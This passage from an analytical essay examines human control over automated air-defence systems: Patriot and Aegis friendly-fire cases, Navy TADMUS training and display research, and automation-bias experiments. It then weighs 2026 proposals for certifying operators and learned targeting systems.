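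Both cases are also failures, and successful supervision rarely leads to an inquiry. A reporter who accompanied Patriot units told CBS that operators had seen false ballistic missiles on their screens, some of them friendly aircraft, and wondered whether they were real. Bode and Watts rightly quote this as evidence of bad classification, but it also suggests that crews did not shoot at everything the computer reported. They shot at two false missiles, which could be all they faced in the war, or so few that they held fire on 99% of them if they faced 200. Without the total, nobody can say how close the crews came to simply letting the system fire.

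### Whether anyone can supervise reliably

Hawley says it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The Defense Science Board saw too little human control and asked for more, but Hawley doubts that people can exercise that control well even when they have it.

Scharre provides a counterexample. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov succeeded because he knew something about the enemy that the computer did not take into account. His job was also to report the attack, not fire at it, so he had minutes to decide and his superiors could still have decided differently. A Patriot crew has less time and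 less chance for a superior to step in. One correct judgement also cannot show how often officers in Petrov's position would be right.

Another shootdown suggests that removing automatic fire does not solve the problem. In January 2020, an Iranian crew operating a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. Commanders had warned the crew several times to expect cruise missiles. The operator had only about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and tried to get authorisation, but the message did not get through. Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether the system was in automatic mode, but they think manual mode is more likely because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the computer should not have confused them.

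If so, the crew made the identification and the decision themselves, and got both wrong. Bode and Watts argue that blaming the operators distracts from how the technology leaves them little time and a poor picture of the airspace. Short warning and lost communications would also hamper a crew with much simpler equipment. Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control that cover such problems: operators need to understand how the system works and fails, know what is happening around them, and be able to question its choice of target. The crew in the Tornado case lacked at least the second, and the tactical director in the F/A-18 case lacked a working knowledge of the mode.

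Arms Control Wonk's *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, an independent and unofficial analysis, examines a possible failure by a Patriot crew. It links video of an American-operated launch to damage in a neighbourhood on Sitra island. The interceptor in the video flies low towards the horizon and disappears behind a building, and a flash follows 1.3 seconds later. The video cannot show which mode the crew was using, so it is limited evidence about supervision. But if a missile can cause damage within seconds of launch, a supervisor's power to abort it in flight may be of little use.

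Hawley accepts that some organisations, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, manage dangerous and unpredictable work well for long periods. Their members expect things to go wrong and look for small errors before they grow. He did not think that Patriot units met this standard in 2017. His doubt therefore applies most strongly to a lone operator waiting for a rare mistake. A unit that reports known faults, regularly confirms its engagement mode and shares a current picture of friendly aircraft gives that operator fewer mistakes to catch. Gettysburg lacked some of this support, and its strike group's battle watch captain let almost five minutes pass without ordering a cease-fire.

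### The limits of manual control against ballistic missiles

Hawley still thinks that a large salvo of ballistic missiles clearly requires automatic fire. In his view, a crew that trusts the system too little in such an attack makes the opposite mistake to the crews of 2003, who trusted it too much.

A rough calculation shows where the limit lies. If air resistance is ignored, a ballistic missile launched at 45 degrees at a target R metres away flies for

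√(2R / 9.81) seconds

A ballistic missile launched from 150 km away takes 175 seconds to arrive. It climbs to 37.5 km and falls back to 20 km about 147 seconds after launch. Suppose the defenders want to hit it at 20 km or higher, in case it carries chemicals. If the radar has a firm track after 60 seconds and the interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach the missile, the crew has 62 seconds to fire.

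A minute is enough for a person to approve or refuse one shot, but not to work out by hand where the interceptor will meet the incoming missile. It also allows only a few separate decisions. If each takes 15 seconds, the crew can deal with four missiles that arrive together, but a fifth would get through. A request to another headquarters would take much of that minute even for a single missile, which is why the Air Force's rule was so restrictive.

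Patriot crews engaged nine missiles over 30 days in 2003, an average of about one every three days. The public counts do not show how many arrived together, but that average is far from the massed attack that justifies automatic fire. For much of the war, crews could probably have stayed in semi-automatic mode and switched to automatic when there were signs of a salvo, though they would have risked switching too late.

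Independent evidence of a launch would have made that choice easier. Other sensors observed at least eight of the nine intercepts well enough for the Defense Science Board to judge afterwards that they had succeeded. But the Board found that the communication links needed to combine data from different sensors during the fighting were not in place.

Restricting automatic fire to ballistic missiles is not enough to protect friendly aircraft. The batteries in the F/A-18 case were already in automatic mode for ballistic missiles only, but this did not protect the pilot because the system had classified a false track as a ballistic missile.

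## Training crews and designing their displays

A false track leads to a wrong shot only if the people watching it accept the system's classification. To prevent the shot, someone has to question that classification, notice what information is missing and persuade a senior officer to wait. If the automation has failed, the crew also has to take over its work. Drills teach little of this because they rehearse a known response to a known cue. After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme to find out whether training and better displays could help.

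### What drills leave out

The Army board that investigated the 2003 Patriot shootdowns criticised training for relying on "rote drills". Hawley writes that completing these drills had become the working test of whether an operator was ready to join a crew. But if every track in an exercise is a real missile, a crew that approves every shot gets a perfect score, even if nobody in it can tell a missile from an aircraft.

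In a drill with 20 real missiles and ten friendly aircraft that the computer has wrongly classified as missiles, a crew that fires at every track gets 20 of 30 decisions right. A crew that refuses to fire at eight of the aircraft and one of the missiles gets 27 right but lets a missile through, so instructors need to count missed missiles and shots at friendly aircraft separately.

To question a classification, operators have to know how it can go wrong. Drawing on research about trust in automation, Hawley and colleagues recommend that training cover how reliable the system is, what makes it fail and which conditions make failure more likely. Knowing only that the system is usually right doesn't tell operators which tracks to doubt. For example, a Patriot operator has a specific reason to recheck a track classified as a missile if they know that an aircraft with a dead transponder can match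 a missile's profile. Operators need this training even for highly reliable systems. Hawley and colleagues cite results in which more reliable automation did more harm when it failed.

Taking over from the automation is difficult because supervisors lose skill at the work it does. They also talk to each other less, so their teamwork weakens. Regular simulator sessions can slow this decline, but Hawley and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Instructors can still switch off a simulated IFF system without warning and see how long the crew takes to notice.

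The first supervisors of automated systems had often done the same work by hand. Later operators may never have done so, and it is unclear where they will learn to recognise a bad result. Hawley and colleagues suggest spreading the training over a career. Operators would first learn to monitor the system and intervene, then to adjust its settings, and finally to plan its use, with a period of practical work after each stage.

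### Training time and experience

According to Hawley, the Army reduced training for Patriot operators and crews after the 1991 Gulf War and staffed the crews with less experienced people. He does not give the hours of training or years of experience involved. The changes fitted the belief, which he calls a myth, that more automation requires less human expertise. In practice, operators have to learn the automatic mode, the manual work and when to switch between them. Hawley adds that decision-makers thought little more than "a warm body" at the console met the official requirement for "positive human control".

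After 2003, the Army added cases like the two shootdowns to its courses. But by 2017 it had not made the courses much longer, and most of the changes were additions to an old curriculum. Hawley also reports that routine personnel moves still took operators out of hands-on jobs before they became truly proficient.

An example with invented numbers shows why those moves matter. Suppose an operator needs 12 months in the job to become proficient and moves on after 24. If arrivals are spread evenly, half of all operators are proficient at any time, and a crew of three chosen at random has a one in eight chance of including no proficient operator.

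| Length of posting | Share of operators who are proficient | Chance that nobody in a crew of three is proficient |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 33% | 30% |
| 24 months | 50% | 13% |
| 36 months | 67% | 4% |

Better training can have a similar effect. If it shortened the learning period from 12 months to nine, 63% of operators on 24-month postings would be proficient, almost as many as with 36-month postings and the old training.

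The Navy qualifies the officers of an Aegis crew partly ashore and partly on their ship. Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* describes students at the Surface Warfare Officers School on a six-month course that prepares officers to head a ship's department. The captain then decides whom to appoint as tactical action officer. The crew also has to train as a team and with the other ships in its group. An officer can therefore be well qualified but serve in a team that has had little practice together, as on Gettysburg. A captain can also give someone a post before they qualify for it, as with the air-warfare coordinator on Vincennes.

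### The mistakes that TADMUS researchers found

The Office of Naval Research sponsored the TADMUS research programme, which by 1999 had run for about nine years. Researchers began by observing experienced officers who were using the displays of the time in simulated air battles. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) lists the officers' mistakes. They confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. They attributed one track's past actions to another. Some kept their first assessment of a track for the whole scenario, whatever they learned later.

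Investigators of the Vincennes shootdown had considered most of these mistakes as possible explanations. Officers in the laboratory made them without being in any danger, so combat was not necessary to produce them. But the scenarios were very demanding, because the researchers had deliberately filled them with ambiguous aircraft and left little time to deal with each one.

The officers rarely compared several explanations. An analysis of their work found that 87% of the information they exchanged to assess a situation involved matching the situation to something familiar, and 12% involved building a new explanation of what they saw. Matching is fast and usually adequate, but it works badly if the first match is wrong or important information is missing.

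### Displays that show history and doubt

The researchers built a prototype display for the captain and the tactical action officer. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, explains what each part was for. The table lists the five parts most relevant to the mistakes above.

| Part of the display | What it shows | Mistake it is meant to prevent |
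|---|---|---|
| Track history | The track's past height, speed, course and distance, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Remembering a climb as a descent |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against a threat, and the assumptions behind each conclusion | Looking only at evidence that fits the first idea |
| Comparison to normal values | Which measurements fit a typical threat and which do not | Matching a track to the wrong pattern |
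| Response manager | Planned actions, with the earliest and latest point at which each would work | Forgetting a warning or a defensive measure |
| Priority list and alerts | The most urgent tracks and the next action for each | Concentrating on one track and missing others |

Hutchins and colleagues distinguish a command display, which tells users what to do, from a status display, which gives them the information behind a recommendation. They mostly chose status displays. Officers who had tried earlier versions wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire, and the designers kept it available.

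The basis for assessment is the most useful part for a track like those that misled Gettysburg's crew. For a silent track approaching a carrier, it could list the inbound course and missing IFF reply as evidence of an attack, and height and speed typical of a fighter as evidence against one. It could also list the assumptions behind the word "threat", such as that all friendly aircraft had landed. An operator who saw this would know to ask the carrier whether any were still in the air. Hutchins and colleagues cite a study in which Army intelligence analysts were less biased towards their first idea when a display showed how uncertain the enemy's positions were.

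The design assumes a fixed set of possible conclusions, so it may leave out an unusual explanation, such as a false track caused by interference. It can also repeat a sensor's mistake in a well-organised list. Because the prototype displayed its own verdict of "threat" or "non-threat", a hurried officer could accept it without reading the evidence beneath.

### The display experiment

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version with eight teams of expert Navy officers in a simulated combat information center. Each team completed four peacekeeping scenarios, two with the prototype and two with only the usual displays, and the researchers varied the order. They recorded which tracks the officers considered important, what actions they took and what they said to each other.

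With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. There was no clear difference near the end, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. The teams also took significantly more of the required defensive actions against imminent threats in time. They talked less because they had less need to ask for sensor readings. Observers who checked once a minute found the captain or the tactical action officer using the prototype 66% of the time.

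The researchers had predicted that better-informed officers would wait longer before taking provocative steps, but the teams warned aircraft by radio, or illuminated them with a fire-control radar, about as often with the prototype as without it. Some of the experts who scored the runs may be right that warnings were a poor measure, because a confident officer might reasonably decide not to give one, but they argued this only after the result.

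Teams with the prototype asked somewhat more often which track an order referred to. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers thought the display had made officers more precise about tracks and so more likely to notice an ambiguous order. This finding is relevant to Captain Rogers's theory that an operator on Vincennes called up the wrong aircraft by its old track number.

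The experiment is good evidence that experienced officers found threats sooner with the new display, but weaker evidence that they would have avoided firing on an airliner. The officers rated the basis for assessment highly as a way to avoid attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but Morrison and colleagues do not report how many wrong shots they took. More defensive action is an improvement only if the track is a threat. The experiment also could not separate the effects of the display's parts. The researchers dropped the comparison to normal values from the next version because officers disliked it and did not use it as intended.

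### The team-training experiment

The last TADMUS experiment, described by Johnston, Fiore and colleagues (2002) in *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision*, combined the display with training. It involved 96 Navy officers in 16 teams of six. The officers averaged 9.6 years of service and had at least 48 hours of practice on the simulator. Eight teams received the training and the new display, and eight used the standard equipment after ordinary preparation. Every team then defended a ship in four 30-minute scenarios.

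According to the plan for the experiment by Johnston, Paris and Smith, the training lasted five and a half hours:

- Each officer spent two and a half hours on a computer course about making decisions with ambiguous information.
- The team spent half an hour learning to recognise good and bad teamwork.
- It spent another two and a half hours on two practice scenarios, with a structured discussion after each.

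During these discussions, the team could replay the scenario on the new display and stop at a difficult moment. For example, the rules of engagement required the crew to confirm that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it, but in the Persian Gulf an aircraft could come within weapons range of the ship before leaving that airspace. Inexperienced students often handled this badly, and the replay let them work out a response before it happened again. An instructor led most of the first discussion, and the student acting as captain led the second.

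Two raters who did not know which teams had received the training judged from transcripts whether each team had acted correctly and on time. They agreed on 97% of judgements on average, although earlier TADMUS studies had struggled to get raters to agree. Other measures covered teamwork and how much effort the officers felt they made. Johnston, Fiore and colleagues summarise an analysis of the experiment, which found that teams with the training and display made better decisions, but they do not say how much better.

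The result supports the combination but does not show how much the training contributed. The trained teams spent two days on the experiment and the other teams spent one, so extra time and attention may also have helped. The researchers could not assign officers to the two conditions at random, though they tried to balance the teams' specialities. The training also taught a common vocabulary for decisions, which the raters may have recognised in the transcripts.

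Navy trials of the structured discussion alone were also encouraging. In a trial of 25 command-and-control teams, those that used it developed a more accurate understanding of teamwork, and in another trial of 13 teams, those that used it worked together better.

### Speaking up to the captain

Much of the work in a combat information center follows a practice called command by negation. Watchstanders announce what they are about to do, and the tactical action officer intervenes if it is wrong. This saves time, but it puts the officer in much the same position as someone supervising automatic fire. An officer too busy to follow the announcements may let a mistake through.

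A junior watchstander who doubts an identification can help the captain by reporting a fact that someone can verify and requesting a specific decision. On Vincennes, an officer told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial, but his warning changed nothing. A report such as "The aircraft is climbing through 11,000 feet, request hold fire while we check the F-14 report" is more useful than "Possible commercial air", which only adds an opinion for the captain to weigh. Crews can practise this wording, and captains can practise answering with "hold fire" or a reason to continue.

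The TADMUS discussions provided some of this practice. Each team reviewed how its members had exchanged information, communicated, supported each other and taken the initiative. Members had to recall, in front of the person acting as captain, particular moments when the team had done badly. But in the final experiment that person was another lieutenant on the same course. On a ship, an enlisted operator may have to contradict a captain many ranks higher who can influence the operator's career, so the experiment cannot show whether the training would make that operator speak up.

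### What reached ships

TADMUS's influence on the fleet is easier to trace in training than in displays. The Navy refined the teamwork method for instructors aboard ships. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced computer trainer for sailors based on TADMUS findings. They explain that smaller budgets, fewer people and more overseas operations had increased the emphasis on training aboard ship. Their account does not establish how many crews used the trainer.

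The displays in the TADMUS papers ran on personal computers connected to, or synchronised with, a simulator. The papers do not report an installation in a warship's combat system. The explanations that newer versions of Aegis give with their recommendations resemble the basis for assessment in TADMUS, but the Aegis designers could have reached the idea independently.

### Measuring an effect on rare mistakes

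Researchers can measure the effects of training in a simulator. Across 72 experimental programmes with 8,439 participants in many kinds of work, training improved teamwork by an average of about 0.7 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average trained team did better than about three-quarters of untrained teams.

The true average may be lower. Eduardo Salas, a psychologist who co-edited a 1998 book on the TADMUS research, warns in the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Team Training Save Lives?* that successful programmes get published and failures do not. He adds that finding out whether people liked a course or learned from it is fairly easy, but finding out whether they changed how they work or whether safety improved is much harder.

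The effect of air defence training on friendly fire in combat is almost impossible to measure directly. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties. Suppose better training halved that rate. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in 41,000, the Army would need about 123,000 sorties, or three campaigns of the same size, in which crews shot down no friendly aircraft. Even then, it could not credit the training alone, because it also changed the crews' orders and equipment after 2003.

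Simulators can measure a more common event, an operator's approval of a shot at a false target. The rate of such approvals is one of the figures a commander needs when choosing between human approval and automatic fire. Suppose training reduces the share of wrong shots that operators approve from 20% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between trained and untrained groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 200 false tracks for each group. With eight teams in each group, as in the last TADMUS experiment, each team would face 25 false tracks, or about six in each of four scenarios. The researchers would probably need more, because decisions by the same team are not independent. They would also have to include real attackers, since a crew that refused every shot would otherwise get a perfect score.

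A recent experiment on shipboard firefighting suggests that such tests should not rely on how ready operators feel. In *Impact of Decision-Support Tools on Novice Workload in VR*, Yu, Rowan and colleagues (2025) had 33 novices lead a fire team in virtual reality. Each tried the task without help, with written prompts, with spoken instructions and with both. They performed better with every kind of help, and spoken instructions gave the largest improvement, about 10% on average. But neither their ratings of mental effort nor measurements of heart rate and skin response differed significantly between the conditions. The novices seemed largely unaware of the extra demands of working without help.

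The improvement may not be as large in air defence. The firefighters had to look around a smoky compartment, so spoken advice left their eyes free, whereas an air-defence crew already has to follow several voices on its circuits. The mismatch between performance and perceived effort matters more for training. If it also occurs in air-defence crews, a new operator who has just approved a shot at a friendly aircraft may still confidently tell an instructor that they are coping.

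## Applying the experience to teams of people and AI systems

The classic air-defence systems follow rules that people wrote. Engineers build a learned system by giving a program many labelled examples, such as radar tracks or photographs, and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The program can then recognise things that nobody knows how to describe in a rule, but people cannot tell from those numbers why it called one object a missile and another an aircraft. Only some lessons from air defence carry over to such systems.

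| Feature | Classic air defence | Learned systems | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable rules | Engineers can trace which conditions a track met | Engineers have to infer the reason from tests | Not for investigators, but largely for crews |
| Narrow task | Sorts objects in the air | May also look for vehicles and people on the ground | Only if the task stays narrow |
| Known failure modes | Crews can learn the main ones | Any list is incomplete | Partly |
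| Testing | Covers the situations testers thought of | Covers situations like those in the test data | Partly |
| Software changes | Editing a rule changes a stated condition | Retraining can change any answer | Poorly |
| Time to intervene | Depends on the speed and number of attackers | Depends on these and on the number of recommendations | Yes |
| Operator training | Teaches crews when to doubt the system | Has the same purpose | Yes, but crews need more of it after retraining |

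### When nobody writes the rules

The advocacy group ARI describes Aegis and Patriot as IF-THEN programs whose failures engineers could trace afterwards. This traceability helped the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown trace the error to an overly broad description of a missile. With a learned classifier, investigators would have had to run many similar tracks through the program to find the cause. Engineers could then have retrained the classifier, but they would have had to test whether retraining had removed the fault.

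Readable rules helped the crew less, because they saw a missile symbol but not the conditions that produced it. Aegis operators were also unsure how their own rules would interact. Rule-based systems were therefore already partly opaque to their users, and the case for displays that show evidence and uncertainty applies to machine-learning systems too.

ARI also describes learned systems as not deterministic, which is misleading because a trained program normally gives the same answer to the same input unless someone updates it. An enemy can exploit this consistency by studying the system and designing an input that fools it. Researchers have made an image-recognition program read a stop sign as a speed limit by sticking tape to the sign. Air-defence crews also face deception. They can learn that Phalanx may fire at chaff, but nobody can give them a complete list of the patterns that would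 fool a learned system.

Test results become less informative when conditions change. According to ARI, the image recognition in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to find objects in pictures, was at first trained on images from the Middle East. It worked poorly in Ukraine until engineers added images from there. Suppose a learned classifier mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile during testing. In a new region, 5% of the friendly aircraft are of a type missing from its training data, and it mistakes one in 20 of those for a missile. The overall error rate rises to about 3.5 in 1,000, and even a long series of clean tests in the old region would not have revealed the problem.

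In a 2018 report for the research organisation CNA, Larry Lewis expects traditional testing to be unsuitable for weapons that adapt over time. Engineers can avoid part of the problem by freezing a program before they deploy it, but they still have to test every retrained version. A retrained version might make 80 errors on 10,000 test tracks where the old one made 100. If 50 of those 80 errors are on tracks that the old version got right, the crew's experience of when to trust the system is partly out of date, even though the new version is better overall.

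The analogy also holds better for some tasks than for others. A program that helps a radar separate missiles from clutter does much the same work as the classic system. The task is much harder if the targets are people, because a wounded or surrendering soldier is no longer a lawful target. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) discusses philosophers who doubt that machines can recognise when this has happened. He thinks technology may eventually solve the problem, but notes that commanders could avoid it by limiting the weapons to targets such as armoured vehicles.

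Time to intervene is just as scarce with learned systems, though sometimes for a different reason. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an American unit of 20 people that used the Maven Smart System to find targets. It performed comparably to a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 people. If the two handled similar numbers of targets, the newer unit had about a hundredth as much human attention for each one. No incoming missile set a deadline, so commanders could restore some of that attention by adding reviewers or accepting fewer targets.

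### Experiments on following machine advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice when identifying aircraft. Their sample was about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden.

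In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that source had completed extensive testing or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was correct. In the remaining rounds, the participant received no recommendation.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that further knowledge corrects this. The initial rise is modest, at one more changed answer in every 20 rounds. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is uncertain,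 because very few participants were near the top of the scale. Only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

About half of the advice was correct, so a changed answer does not necessarily show automation bias. Rejecting good advice is the opposite mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite Vincennes as an example and write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner, but the released investigation contains no such identification.

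In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often. The paper's summary tables give rates of 14% for the cadets and 23% for the public, while its main text gives 6.5% and 11.6%.

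The text also breaks the lower rates down by the source of the advice:

| Source of the advice | Cadets who changed their answer | Public who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The cadets responded to how well tested the source was and hardly at all to whether it was a machine. They were more enthusiastic than the public about the uses of AI but less convinced of its accuracy. Cadets who disagreed that AI is more accurate than people outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 percentage points, while among the public those who agreed were ahead by 26.6 points.

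Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better matched to the system's merits. They suggest military education as a reason but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Another possible reason is that the cadets were better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, whereas the public identified 52%, little better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to accept advice from a source described as well tested. The groups also differed in nationality and the share of women, and the public had taken part three years earlier.

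In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, members of the public switched to wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. This figure excludes people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. In air defence, an operator who independently makes the same mistake as the computer will also approve the shot.

Both experiments used scripted advice, so they measure how people respond to something described as AI, not how well they work with a real system. A real classifier would also be right far more than half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. The participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while a Patriot operator sees the computer's label first. Real operators may therefore rely on the machine more than these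 participants did. Where time allows, designers could have operators enter their own identification before the display shows the system's.

### Three views of human control

Bode and Watts argue that air defence has gradually made a reduced form of human control seem acceptable. They catalogued automated functions in 28 air-defence systems and studied failures involving four. In their account, designers automated one task after another until operators mostly supervised, with little time and too much to understand. At least 89 militaries use air-defence systems, and few governments treat this arrangement as a problem. They argue that it has therefore become an unspoken norm, and that it weakens efforts at the United Nations to make meaningful human control a legal requirement.

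They want governments to reveal how crews actually use automatic modes and to adopt a treaty that makes their three conditions for meaningful control binding. They consider control at the moment of use decisive and think that neither careful design and testing beforehand nor training alone can replace it.

The case studies show how human control can fail, but not how often, because Bode and Watts selected failures. Militaries have also sometimes tightened control, as the US Air Force did with Patriot in 2003. Deveraux is only one author, but he reasons in much the way Bode and Watts warn about, using accepted defensive practice to help justify something broader. He cites Patriot, Aegis and naval mines as precedents for weapons that attack without individual approval, and he expects military analysts to extend the argument about short reaction times to offensive weapons.

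In the CNA report, Lewis argues that the UN talks have concentrated too much on the moment of firing. People also often misidentify targets. Such mistakes caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan, and friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 American casualties in the major fighting in Iraq in 2003. In Afghanistan, commanders reduced civilian casualties partly by making some decisions earlier. For example, they studied normal civilian activity in an area beforehand so that soldiers were less likely to mistake it for an attack.

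Lewis would judge weapons by how many mistaken attacks occur and spread safeguards across planning, policy, testing and use. He applies this to the F/A-18 that Patriot shot down in 2003. An American radar plane was tracking the fighter and reporting it as friendly, but Patriot did not match the report to its own track. Besides the order that made the launchers ready and the automatic launch that followed, CNA lists five points where people could have reduced the danger:

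- Planners chose to put Patriot batteries in that area.
- They did not set up safe corridors for returning aircraft.
- The radar plane's crew did not work towards a shared picture with the other units.
- The Patriot operators did not compare the available reports with their own track.
- Nobody discussed the engagement with a higher headquarters that might have known more.

If five independent safeguards each stopped half of all mistaken engagements, about 3% would get through. If one of the five is the person who approves the shot, removing that person would double this to about 6%, but relying on that person alone would let half through. This supports both Lewis's case for safeguards at every stage and Bode and Watts's case for keeping the last one effective.

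Judging by outcomes works best when mistakes are frequent enough to count. A study cited by Lewis found that drones in Afghanistan had civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite the drones' good cameras and precise weapons. He blames problems in the wider targeting process, such as poor exchange of information. Wrong engagements in air defence are too rare for a similar comparison. The airliners shot down in 1988 and 2020 also give reason to doubt Lewis's view that air defence is a setting where civilians are rare or easy to identify.

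A third group of writers starts from the shortage of time during an attack, which forces officers to decide beforehand, when they set the conditions and switch the weapon on. Deveraux argues that human judgement matters most at this stage. Lewis partly agrees, since he thinks automatic identification improves defence against supersonic missiles flying just above the sea.

On this view, trust should rest on what people know about a system before the attack. Deveraux's main requirements are certified operators, clear limits on the weapon and a record of what goes wrong. He also quotes a colleague, Anthony Pfaff, who argues that commanders may have more reason to trust an explainable system than a more accurate one, because they can assess its risks and adjust their controls as conditions change.

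The argument that there is too little time for human approval is strong when defending against a fast missile, as the earlier calculations of warning time show. It is weaker for a weapon that searches for targets in enemy territory, because the attacker usually chooses when to begin and can often wait for approval. The better argument for delegation in that case is that jamming may cut the link to the operator, but nobody can then stop the weapon.

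### Checking the 2026 proposals against past failures

Two proposals from 2026 would turn parts of these arguments into rules. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to set conditions for using autonomous weapons, while ARI wants Congress to require both time for human decisions and certification before purchase. The table lists what each measure could have done had it applied to the systems in earlier failures.

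| Measure | Failure it could have addressed | Failure it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Certify operators (Deveraux) | F/A-18, 2003: an exam could have covered what "ready" does in automatic mode | Gettysburg: a certificate would not have revealed that IFF was faulty that night |
| Specify who may release the weapon (Deveraux) | F/A-18, 2003: automatic fire would have needed its own explicit order | Vincennes: the captain had the authority and used it |
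| Restrict areas, times and targets (Deveraux) | Jarrett: its crew could have blocked fire towards Missouri | F/A-18, 2003: automatic fire was already limited to ballistic missiles |
| Report mishaps to a shared database (Deveraux) | Gettysburg: other units could have learned of the IFF faults | Tornado: exercises had already exposed poor IFF, and nobody had fixed it |
| Require five seconds for a human decision (ARI) | F/A-18, 2003: the director might have noticed that a launch was coming | Tornado: the crew already had about a minute |
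| Certify systems before purchase (ARI) | Tornado: tests with friendly aircraft could have exposed the broad missile description | Stark: the crew had left the gun on standby |

Both proposals largely leave out automated air defence systems. Deveraux treats rapid missile defence as accepted teamwork between people and machines and calls systems such as Patriot "not worth evaluating further". ARI would exempt time-critical defensive systems from the five-second rule. This makes sense for a missile seconds from impact, but a ship or battery can use the same system against slower aircraft. Basing the exemption on the threat and the operating mode would therefore be safer than basing it on the type of weapon.

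Deveraux proposes that the Army create a formal qualification for operators of autonomous weapons, with academic work and graded simulated missions. Like any air-defence drill, the missions would need to include false targets to be useful. Individual certificates are also a poor measure of how well a team works together, and teamwork was a weakness on Gettysburg.

He would choose the level of command that may release a weapon according to the weapon and the theatre, and he warns against keeping that authority too high. The attack on USS Stark supports this warning, because the tactical action officer could not reach the captain by phone. He would also have staffs complete a checklist covering where the weapon may operate, what it may attack and how long it may go without human contact.

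One of Deveraux's examples shows how hard such limits are to set. He imagines a swarm of small drones that protects ground troops by flying into enemy drones and aircraft. An operator would supervise the swarm, but the commander could end that supervision if the unit was about to be overrun. A unit in that position is likely to call for air support, so the swarm would lose its supervisor just as friendly aircraft arrived. Deveraux accepts that it may be difficult to tell friend from enemy and wants planners to account for friendly aircraft. Planners would need to set a protected route for those aircraft before the fight, or an order that grounds the swarm when they are on their way.

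ARI bases its five-second minimum partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars grasp their surroundings. Drivers given less than about three seconds understood very little, and extra time beyond about seven seconds helped less. Checking an aircraft's identity can take much longer, especially if the evidence is on another ship. ARI also writes that the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry put the time at about a minute. That crew needed better information and a reason to doubt the computer more than it needed another five seconds. In the F/A-18 case, according to CNA, the system fired a few seconds after the order to make the launchers ready. A delay could have helped, but only if the display had shown that a launch was coming.

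ARI's proposal for certification before purchase is better suited to learned systems. A developer would have to document the system's training data and its gaps, the conditions in which it was tested, its known failures and the uses for which it was not certified. A captain entering a new region could then check whether the system had been tested on local traffic. The developer would also have to show that people can find out why the system gave an answer. Deveraux doubts that this will always be possible and suggests relying more on audits after use. However, such audits cannot protect the first aircraft that the system misidentifies.

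The certificate would also need renewing whenever engineers retrain the system, because it describes the version they tested. It could not cover faults that develop at sea or rules the crew adds later.
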